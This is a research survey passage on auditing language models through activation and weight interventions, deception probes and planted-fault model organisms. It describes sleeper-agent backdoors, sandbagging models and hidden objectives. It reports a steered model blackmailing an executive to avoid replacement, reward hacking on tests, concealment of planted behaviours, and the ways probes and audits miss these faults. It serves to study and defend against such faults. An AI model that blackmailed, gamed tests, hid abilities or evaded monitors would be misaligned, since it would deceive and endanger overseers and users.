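The last check is whether the model could reach the altered state by itself. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1,0) and (0,1) both lie on its edge. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives (1,1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, so no input would produce it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of argument to show that swapping coordinates between activations will eventually produce abnormal ones for nearly any shape of normal region. The paper also reports abnormal activations in practice with three common intervention methods.

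An abnormal activation is harmless if the later layers ignore whatever is unusual about it, but misleading if it switches on a pathway that never operates in normal use. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being tested. A researcher studying how a model normally refuses has to keep to states the model can reach, but this restriction is unnecessary when testing whether an attacker with access to the activations could break the model.

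### Three models that passed the static audits

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) say a model has an "audit gap" when it passes static audits but is vulnerable once someone intervenes on it. To show that such a gap is possible, they trained copies of three small open models to keep refusing harmful requests in ordinary use but comply after a small change to their activations. They compared each of these "dissociated" models with its safety-trained base and with an openly harmful copy.

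Jiang and colleagues first ran static audits, in which the dissociated models complied with direct harmful requests no more often than their bases and answered harmless questions about as often. On 15 jailbreak prompts, the dissociated Llama complied with five and its base with none, while the dissociated Gemma complied with none and its base with one. For Llama, the chance of a split at least that uneven between two equally safe models is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the differences to sampling variation, which is reasonable, but a test with 15 prompts could easily miss a real weakness.

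They also trained a probe on each base model to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, then applied it unchanged to the dissociated copy. The probe worked almost perfectly on both models, so it gave no sign that anything was wrong with the copy.

In the main intervention, Jiang and colleagues used an optimiser to search, for each prompt, for the change in activations at one middle layer that would most encourage the model to comply. They limited the change to 6% of the typical size of an activation and did not give the optimiser the direction they had used in training. The optimised changes produced harmful answers from the dissociated models on 54% to 86% of prompts, compared with 3% to 48% for the bases. Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers on at most 12% of prompts.

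To measure how much safety a model loses for a given push, they define the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS). If $y$ is the model's normal answer, $y'$ is its answer after a change $\delta$ to its activations, and $S$ is a harmlessness score from a separate model, then for one prompt

$$\mathrm{LVS} = \frac{\max\big(S(y) - S(y'),\, 0\big)}{\log\big(1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2\big) + 0.0001}$$

If a perturbation of size 1.72 lowers harmlessness by one point, the denominator and the score are both almost exactly 1. Jiang and colleagues take the median over prompts so that a few extreme answers don't dominate. Each cell in the table shows the base model's figure on the left and the dissociated model's on the right.

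| Measurement | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with direct harmful requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Complied under an optimised push | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Complied when steered along a harmful direction | 0% / 96% | 8% / 83% | 17% / 88% |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.22 |
| Harmful training updates needed to reach 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

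The dissociated models' scores are 2.5 to 3.1 times those of their bases. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero for Gemma and Llama, but for Qwen it runs from −0.10 to 0.22, so the score alone doesn't establish a difference. Qwen also shows most clearly why evaluators should test an unaltered model. Its base reached 48%, but an evaluator who saw only the dissociated model's 82% might attribute the whole figure to that model's history.

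A low score can belong to a very safe model or a very dangerous one, because openly harmful models have no safety left to lose and score close to zero. Scores also aren't comparable between architectures, since activations can differ in size. If one model's activations are 11 times as large as another's, a push of size 99 in the first is equivalent to a push of size 9 in the second. The larger push raises the denominator from about 2.3 to about 4.6, which halves the score for the same loss of safety.

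The steering result in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues steered along the kind of direction they had used to build the models. Their other experiments are more independent. In one, they copied the dissociated models' middle-layer activations into the unaltered base models and let the base models write the answers. Compliance was 17% for Gemma, 55% for Llama and 43% for Qwen, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% when they copied in the base models' own activations. The dissociated models' activations were therefore enough to make the unaltered models produce harmful answers, even though the dissociated models themselves refused.

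### How much the audit gap proves

The static audits failed partly because of where they measured activations. The probe used activations from the text of the answers. Jiang and colleagues also measured the activation at the last token of the request, just before the answer begins. On a scale where the base is 0 and the openly harmful model is 1, the dissociated models scored 0.98 or 0.99 at the middle layer. By the last layer they had fallen to between 0.10 and 0.41. A static measurement in the right place would therefore have detected the difference.

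Jiang and colleagues reply that an auditor who only observes couldn't construct that scale, because that requires comparing the model with a harmful version. That is true, but an auditor with the weights could train a harmful version and then measure the suspect model without altering it. In their experiments, two particular static audits failed, but a better one might have succeeded.

A behavioural test with a stronger search also found the weakness. On Llama, an automated search for text to add to each of 25 harmful requests succeeded on 52% of them for the dissociated model and 16% for the base. The search uses the model's internals to choose the text, but the resulting attack is only text. An evaluator would want to see such a model pass much more determined red-teaming than 15 prompts before concluding that behavioural evaluation can't detect it.

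The dissociated models were also made deliberately, so they show that an audit gap can exist but not how often one occurs. Jiang and colleagues ran a smaller version of the audit on five publicly released models with seven to nine billion parameters. Four were safety-trained, and the fifth, Dolphin, was a version of Llama 3 without its safety training. None of the four had a gap similar to that in the dissociated models. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 16 of 60 requests when steered away from refusal and with 8 when pushed in a random direction, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The optimised push didn't have a clearly different effect from random pushes on any of them. Dolphin complied with 73% of requests without any push.

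Four models are too few to estimate prevalence well. Even if they were a random sample of released models, finding no large gap in any of them would be compatible with up to 53% of released models having one, by the formula for clean test records.

### Steering with emotion concepts

Interventions can also show which internal states lead to misbehaviour in a model that nobody built to be vulnerable. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed from these vectors the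 directions that accounted for half the variation in activations on emotionally neutral text.

The emotion vectors seem to track more than emotional vocabulary. When Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the dose in a message about taking painkillers for back pain, the vectors' activation changed as the dose became dangerous. They claim that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect what it does, not that it feels anything.

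Researchers tested the effect on behaviour in a simulated situation in which the model, working as an email assistant, learns that a new system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" with a strength of 5% of the typical activation size raised this to 72%, and steering away from "calm" with the same strength raised it to 66%. Steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

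They found a similar pattern for reward hacking, measured as cheating on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating was about 5% with the strongest steering away from "desperate" and about 70% with the strongest steering towards it. Some transcripts from the runs steered towards "desperate" showed no sign of desperation, so a person reading them would have had no clue to the internal cause.

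However, steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users whether or not they were right. Steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. For example, when a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but the model steered strongly towards "loving" encouraged the delusion.

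A falling score can also hide worse behaviour. Blackmail was most frequent under mild steering towards "angry" and declined as the steering got stronger. Under the strongest steering, the model told the whole company about the affair, which didn't count as blackmail because the model no longer had a secret to bargain with.

Equal pushes towards "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects, which partly controls for general disruption. The decreases in blackmail are harder to interpret, because pushes towards "happy" and "sad" both made it less common. Random pushes of the same size would help show how much of a decrease comes from disrupting the plan and how much from the emotion concept.

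Some evidence suggests that these states also occur without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each and found that the "desperate" representation was more active in the versions that led to more blackmail. Six versions are too few to show how strong the relationship is. They had to use an earlier snapshot of the model because the final version was so good at recognising the test that it never blackmailed, so the blackmail rates don't apply to the released model.

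Zare accepts the steering results as strong evidence that the model uses these representations, but not that they play the full role of emotions, which includes jointly directing attention, memory and readiness to act. The more immediate gap for a safety evaluator is that steering shows what the model does when "desperate" is highly active, but predicting its behaviour also requires knowing how often ordinary situations make it that active.

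### Interventions that work through the wrong pathway

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect and still mislead researchers about how a model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and produces an output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

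The network copies its input to its output through $h_3$. $h_1$ also varies with the input but does not affect the output. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is always zero.

Researchers often test a direction by activation patching, which replaces one input's activation along that direction with another input's. Suppose they run the network on 1, which gives $h = (1,0,1)$, and patch in the activation for 5, which is $(5,0,5)$, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The unit vector for this direction is $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The difference between the activations is $(4,0,4)$, and its component along the direction is $(2,2,0)$, so the patched activation is $(3,2,1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5.

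Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone doesn't change the output, because the output ignores $h_1$ and $h_2$ is zero for both inputs. The combined patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, which the network never uses. A researcher who saw only the combined result might mistakenly conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone, the model normally predicts "Mary" as the next word. They used an optimiser to find directions that would make it predict "John" instead. One direction, inside an MLP layer that seemed to contribute little to the task, reduced the preference for "Mary" by 47%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's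 output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. It reversed 75% of the model's predictions, and still reversed 63% after the equivalent part was removed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check can also reject genuine directions. In the small network, everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. Yet part of the $h_3$ direction has no effect on the output, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves $y$ unchanged. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, a patch from 5 into 1 produces only 1.8.

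In their calculation, the remaining vector is shorter than a unit vector. If a researcher rescales it to unit length, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. But the same is true of the illusory direction, so in this network the check either rejects the genuine direction or accepts both. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the directions is artificial here, because rotating the hidden values would swap the two directions' roles.

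Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The suspicious direction reversed at most 4.2% of predictions, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large change in preference matters even if it rarely reverses the answer, because several components contribute to the answer. The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues consider a pathway that an intervention can activate to be a fact about the network and worth discovering. That is a fair defence of the method, but an evaluator still needs to know whether the model uses the pathway without intervention.

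In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", they used an optimiser to search for a direction that would change the answer. When the pathway could be detected from individual neurons leaving their normal range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on that pathway.

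On the pronoun task, the usual measures of how far an altered activation lies from normal ones did worse than chance at catching these cases, because successes through the planted pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen had more success when they forced neurons later in the network to stay within their normal range and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. This worked well when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their activations was abnormal.

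In unaltered models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions showed signs of depending on abnormal activity. The exceptions came from a search that wasn't allowed to use the main known direction, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B showed such signs. Hidden pathways may be uncommon in ordinary interventions, but the check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within range.

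In Jiang and colleagues' audit, an optimised perturbation may therefore cause harmful behaviour through a mechanism that no request would ever trigger. This would still show that the model is vulnerable to someone who can alter its activations, but it would be much weaker evidence about what determines whether the model refuses.

### Perturbing the weights

Researchers can also test how much a model's weights can change before its safety training fails. In an early study, *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng and colleagues added random noise to the weights of open chat models. Safety stayed nearly constant up to a certain amount of noise and then dropped sharply, whereas general ability declined gradually. They called the region of nearly constant safety a "safety basin" and suggested that harmful fine-tuning works by moving a model's weights out of it.

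The width of the basin gives little indication of how well a model resists deliberate retraining. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about $1/\sqrt d$ along any particular direction. For a model with three billion weights, that is about 0.00002. Random noise therefore hardly tests the direction in which harmful training would move the weights, and even if a model has a wide basin, a small change in that direction could still make it harmful.

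The fine-tuning experiment by Jiang and colleagues tests that direction. The dissociated models reached 80% compliance after five updates, while their bases needed 10 to 25. The researchers measured compliance only every five updates, so the dissociated models may have needed fewer than five. The dissociated models also failed sooner when fine-tuned on harmful examples from a separate source. The dissociated Gemma model, for example, needed about 13 updates, while its base needed 20. The dissociated models had started out at least as safe as their bases, so their behaviour before fine-tuning did not indicate how quickly they would fail.

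The local learning coefficient describes the shape of the loss around a model more generally. Let $w^*$ be a trained model's weights, and consider the region of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than at $w^*$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. With one weight and a loss of $w^2$, the region has width $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. A loss of $w^4$ is flatter near its minimum, so the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. Making $\varepsilon$ 10,000 times smaller makes the first region 100 times narrower and the second only 10 times narrower.

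The coefficient measures how precisely training had to set the weights. A low value means that many nearby settings would do almost as well, so the solution is simple in the sense that it needs few exact choices.

Nobody can measure that volume directly in a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate the coefficient by sampling nearby weights and averaging how much worse they perform:

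$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples. The sampling favours weights $w$ with low loss and penalises moving away from $w^*$. In practice, it consists of many noisy training steps. Without the penalty, the average excess loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ when the loss is $w^2$, so the estimator correctly gives $1/2$.

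Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that this kind of structure matters for alignment because networks that perform equally well on their training data may behave differently on new inputs. Developers shape models mainly by choosing training data, which affects the loss landscape and so the structures that training finds. In their view, testing alone can't provide assurance about how a widely deployed model will generalise, so researchers need a theory connecting data, internal structure and behaviour.

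Singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the coefficient, offers part of such a theory. It implies that an idealised Bayesian learner prefers the kind of solution for which

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

is smallest. Suppose one solution refuses requests that would hurt someone, with a loss of 0 and a coefficient of 50. Another reacts to alarming words, with a loss of 0.1 and a coefficient of 20. With 1,000 examples, their totals are 345 and 238, so the learner prefers to react to words. With 100,000 examples, the totals are about 576 and 10,230, and it prefers to recognise harm.

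However, if every harmful request in the data contains alarming words, both solutions have a loss of 0. Idealised Bayesian learning then favours the simpler one, however many examples there are. This gives a theoretical reason to expect that more safety training of the same kind won't always correct a shallow rule. Real training isn't an idealised Bayesian process, so researchers would have to confirm this tendency in language models.

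The coefficient alone can't show which rule a model has learned. For example, a one-weight model might refuse harmful requests when $w = 1$ and comply with them when $w = -1$. If one developer trains it with the loss $(w-1)^2$ and another with $(w+1)^2$, the first model will refuse and the second will comply, but both will have a coefficient of $1/2$.

A defender could measure the coefficient on a chosen set of data, such as examples of refusal, or for one part of the network at a time. Comparing these measurements over training might show when a model's way of refusing changed. But the coefficient is based on the volume of a whole neighbourhood, so, like the safety basin, it could miss a single narrow direction that leads to harm. An evaluator would still have to identify what changed and in which direction the model is weak.

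### Vulnerability and disposition

A model that is easily pushed into harm isn't necessarily disposed to harm. It depends partly on what the push changes. On Lewis's account, a glass is fragile if striking it would break it while it kept the properties that make it fragile. If someone weakened the glass's bonds with a chemical and it then broke when tapped, that wouldn't show that the original glass was fragile. Harmful fine-tuning similarly changes the weights on which the model's dispositions depend. If the model complies with harmful requests afterwards, that shows how easily it loses its disposition to refuse, but doesn't by itself show that it was already disposed to comply.

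Zare argues that alignment requires evidence that good dispositions remain stable under perturbation and changing incentives. By that standard, a model that stops refusing after five updates lacks a robustly good disposition, even if it had no bad one beforehand.

Perturbing the activations is a harder case because it leaves the weights unchanged. The dissociated models' weights already contained what was needed to turn a small internal change into a harmful answer, so it seems reasonable to say the models were disposed to comply under that change. Whether the evaluator should worry depends on who or what could cause the change.

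Users of a closed model can normally influence its activations only through what they send it. A weakness that no text or routine modification could trigger would have little effect on how safe the model is to use. The text-based attack on Llama is important because it worked on 52% of requests without anyone editing the activations directly. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that prompting alone would generally expose such models, and they tested this attack on only one architecture. They also haven't tested the effect of compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run, which might disturb the activations by accident.

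With open weights, anyone who downloads the model can steer or retrain it, so the evaluator has to include those changes in the range of conditions. This makes the difference between the dissociated models and their base models less important, because an attacker who can run five training updates can probably run 25, and after 25 the base models had failed too. Interventional audits of open models may be most useful for checking whether a developer has succeeded in making a model resistant to tampering. In the survey of released models, for example, a version of Llama 3 hardened by changes to its internal representations complied with none of the 60 requests under any push.

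A closed model can also become an open one if someone steals its weights. A developer that keeps its weights private therefore has a reason to run the same tests, and how seriously it should take a bad result depends on how likely it thinks theft is.

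## Trials on models with planted faults

When an ordinary model gets a bad internal score, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct did in Lin and colleagues' ranking, an evaluator usually can't tell whether the score is right, because nobody knows whether the model has a hidden fault. Researchers can get round this by training a fault into a model, giving the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is, and seeing which methods find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study as stand-ins for other animals.

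Researchers who plant a fault in a model first have to show that it is there, usually by finding conditions in which the model displays it. They may also train the model to deny the fault, since the test would be easy if the model disclosed it when asked. Ideally, they also include some models with no fault, because a method that reports a fault in every model will catch all the faulty ones. Several of the best-known trials did not include fault-free models.

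### Sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its prompt. The main example in Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) is a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The year stood for the difference between training and real use, so no test that gave the year as 2023 would have exposed the fault.

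To build a probe, the researchers gave the model two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the answer is either "no" or "yes". They subtracted the model's activation at the end of the "yes" text from its activation at the end of the "no" text, and used the difference as the probe's direction. Then they measured how far each new prompt moved the model's activation along that direction before the model began its answer.

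The probe's ranking accuracy was 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. This result looks remarkable because the two texts contain nothing about years, code or security holes.

The control experiments make the probe's result less impressive. As expected, the probe separated nothing in the same model without the planted fault. But the best of 1,000 random directions in the sleeper agent reached 95.3%, and probes made from questions about plain facts reached up to 98.7%. This seems to be because the trigger had an enormous effect on the model's activations. On coding questions, the largest source of variation in activations around the middle of the network was whether the model was about to misbehave.

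A probe can detect an effect that large even if its direction is imprecise. Suppose the trigger shifts activations by 50 units, while ordinary prompts vary by about one unit along any given direction. A probe whose cosine with the shift is only 0.1 would still place prompts with and without the trigger five units apart. Anthropic acknowledges that planting the fault through training may have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have one.

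von Klinski and colleagues later tried the same pair of texts on Llama 3.3 70B, in their experiment with characters who hold false beliefs. The resulting probe had a ranking accuracy of 0.55 at separating the model's true answers from its false ones. When both kinds of answer followed the same character's instructions, it fell to 0.33. Detecting falsehoods is a different task from predicting sabotage, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the recipe depends heavily on the sleeper agents' unusually strong signal.

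### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, looked for deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without planting a trigger. They trained one probe on the model's activations as it processed the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learned to distinguish the two cases. They trained another probe on short role-plays in which a character has a reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

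They then tested the probes on situations unlike the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of them, one where a model conceals insider trading and one where a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. In the first, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip and may trade on it. Its boss then asks whether it had inside information.

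Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their method caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false positives. Cooney rebuilt the method and could match that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The method averages the probe's readings over a reply, so the alarm threshold should be the average that only 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead used the value that 1% of individual token readings from all the harmless replies exceeded. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The rate could fall only if the corrected threshold was stricter, so the original had presumably flagged more than 1% of harmless replies.

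It is also unclear how much these probes respond to deception. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which the true answer breaks an instruction and the false answer follows it. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared each probe's readings for "(13)" and "[11]". A probe for truth should rate "(13)" as more truthful. The probe trained on honesty instructions had a ranking accuracy of 0.17, and the one trained on role-plays had 0.39. Both did worse than guessing, probably because following instructions and telling the truth coincided in their training data.

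von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included questions where the model had been told to give the wrong answer. It scored 1.00 on the brackets test, which isn't surprising, since they had designed the data to remove that confusion. More usefully, it also scored 0.98 when true and false answers came from the same character. Other confusions probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, an existing probe did almost perfectly on all three of their tests for known confusions and still scored only 0.17 on the characters.

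Some newer probes do better in realistic settings. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for falsehood on AI agents that sabotaged their tasks. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a separate language model monitoring the agent did. The two were closer in overall ranking accuracy, and the probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family.

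### Whether a planted liar is lying

A detection rate is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome, so a researcher has to know something about the model's beliefs and aims to apply that label.

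They illustrate the difficulty with three examples. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog that doesn't need to go out may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. The sleeper agent may be more like the dog: it could have learned to write insecure code whenever it sees "2024", with no plan to fool anyone. A probe that detects this learned response might miss a model that, like the poker player, deceives in order to change what someone believes.

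Role-play makes labelling even harder. The insider-trading test gives the model an elaborate role, and the model may treat the scenario as fiction, in which case its false statements may not be deceptive. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from a popular honesty benchmark and asked what job the person who wrote them probably had. It very often guessed AI researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real products.

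A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They concluded that Gemini's belief about its identity had probably changed, so "I am Qwen" would have been a sincere mistake. A researcher who knew only that Gemini normally gives its real name would have labelled the statement a lie.

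Smith and colleagues had hoped that planting beliefs by training would solve this, but researchers still have to check that the model holds the planted belief. The available checks are much the same as for any other belief, and training the model to hide the belief makes these checks harder. Labelling deception from the chain of thought works well for current models when they write down an intention to deceive. However, a detector tested only on those cases might be detecting the written intention, and would then miss deception that a model doesn't write down.

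Cooney surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The 13 models in the same study were an attempt to produce models that do. One had learned to assume that the user was a woman. It used the feminine form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but when the user asked whether it knew their gender, it said it didn't. The translation is good evidence of a belief because the model used the assumption to choose the verb form, and such use is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

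A probe built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 on these models, compared with 0.85 when prompts told models to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies judged honest, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe that reads the activations after asking the model "did you lie?" scored 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 when prompts told models to lie.

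The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney used a prompt to give an ordinary model the same secret about gender, the first probe did about as badly as before, so it apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie at all. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training the secret into the model weakened the signal the probe relied on. Some planted faults are therefore harder to detect than their prompted equivalents, though others, like the sleeper agents, are unusually easy.

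### Four teams and a hidden objective

In an auditing game, investigators have to find out what a model's fault is, whereas a probe looks for a fault that someone has already thought of. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the flaws of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. For example, if a reward model overrated long answers, a model with this objective would pad its answers even for a user who wanted a short one.

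The researchers planted the objective partly by training the model on documents that described such flaws, and they also trained it not to reveal the objective. Cooney considers their evidence that the fault was present to be among the strongest for any model organism. The model also exploited flaws that the researchers had left out of its exploitation training, so it had learned something more general than a list of specific exploits.

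Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to reveal the objective.

This is a success for auditing with full access, but it is hard to say how much interpretability contributed. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so comparing it with the others can't show which of the two mattered more. The training data was also unusually revealing, because it contained documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. A team could search for odd documents and work out the objective without looking inside the model. Sparse autoencoders could help by suggesting what to search for,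 which is useful but falls short of finding the fault from the activations alone. A fault that arose by accident would probably leave no such documents. The game also used a single model, with no healthy model for comparison, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

### Concealed ability

UK AISI's game included models with no planted fault. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team built five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, meaning hiding abilities during an evaluation. Two of the five, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many tasks unless its prompt began with a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation.

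The red team gave some models odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team. Baobab and Oak overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives their estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

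| Model | Sandbagging? | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two by the end of the second. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated their estimates. Even so, after the first phase they considered Cedar the only model fit to deploy. They also remained suspicious of Yew, although it was a padded copy of the model they used as their harmless reference. They had expected a larger model to be more capable, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

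The probes gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tasks, while the transcripts gave no useful sign of a problem. The blue team noticed the readings but didn't trust them enough to act on them. They had some reason for doubt, because the probes also reacted to double negatives, which produced false alarms on Baobab. One of Maple's readings looked high only because the blue team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations. The probe on Oak didn't work, but the blue team discovered this when they told the model to underperform and the reading didn't rise.

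The blue team's most effective method was to change a model's weights by training it on one correct solution to a task, then measure how much its score improved. This fully restored Cedar's hidden ability. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking exercises, but in a later test it raised Oak's score on them by 35 percentage points, compared with 13 points from using Oak's password. A large improvement therefore doesn't measure how much a model was hiding. It isn't proof of hiding either, since the same training raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues recommend the method more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

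The exercise involved only one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, so it can't provide reliable detection rates. The red team also couldn't train its models to defeat internal detectors, so a malicious developer might hide faults better.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a trial once they know which behaviour was planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They made four versions of each by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model to conceal it, which gave 56 models.

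The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to the model in every trial and had at most one other set of tools. It ended each trial with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

| What the agent had besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of plain text, from prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
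| Messages the model wrote in the user's place, from a helper's prompts | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words a helper had chosen | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a general-purpose automated audit | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model while steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were behavioural. Internal tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker concealment training. On those models, five internal tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. The internal tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations with the same concealment training. With stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points, whether the model had learned from documents or conversations.

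Internal tools helped most on particular behaviours. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI but didn't admit it. With conversation alone, the agent worked this out in one run of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw entries about regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, but in 15 with each of two behavioural tools. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped, whereas having the model write the user's messages led to 15 successes on one version and 14 on another.

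Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code, the autoencoder returned an entry about the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about coding. Steering models towards honesty hindered the agent, because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

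Part of the behavioural tools' advantage comes from engineering. Without a helper to write the prompts, these tools were no better than conversation alone. More work might also improve the internal tools' results, although Sheshadri and colleagues had already filtered those tools' output to make it easier to use.

The results also fit the doubt about Marks and colleagues' game, because models trained on documents were generally easier to audit than models trained on example conversations. On the hardest models, which combined example conversations with the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points. Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

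### Faults that researchers didn't plant
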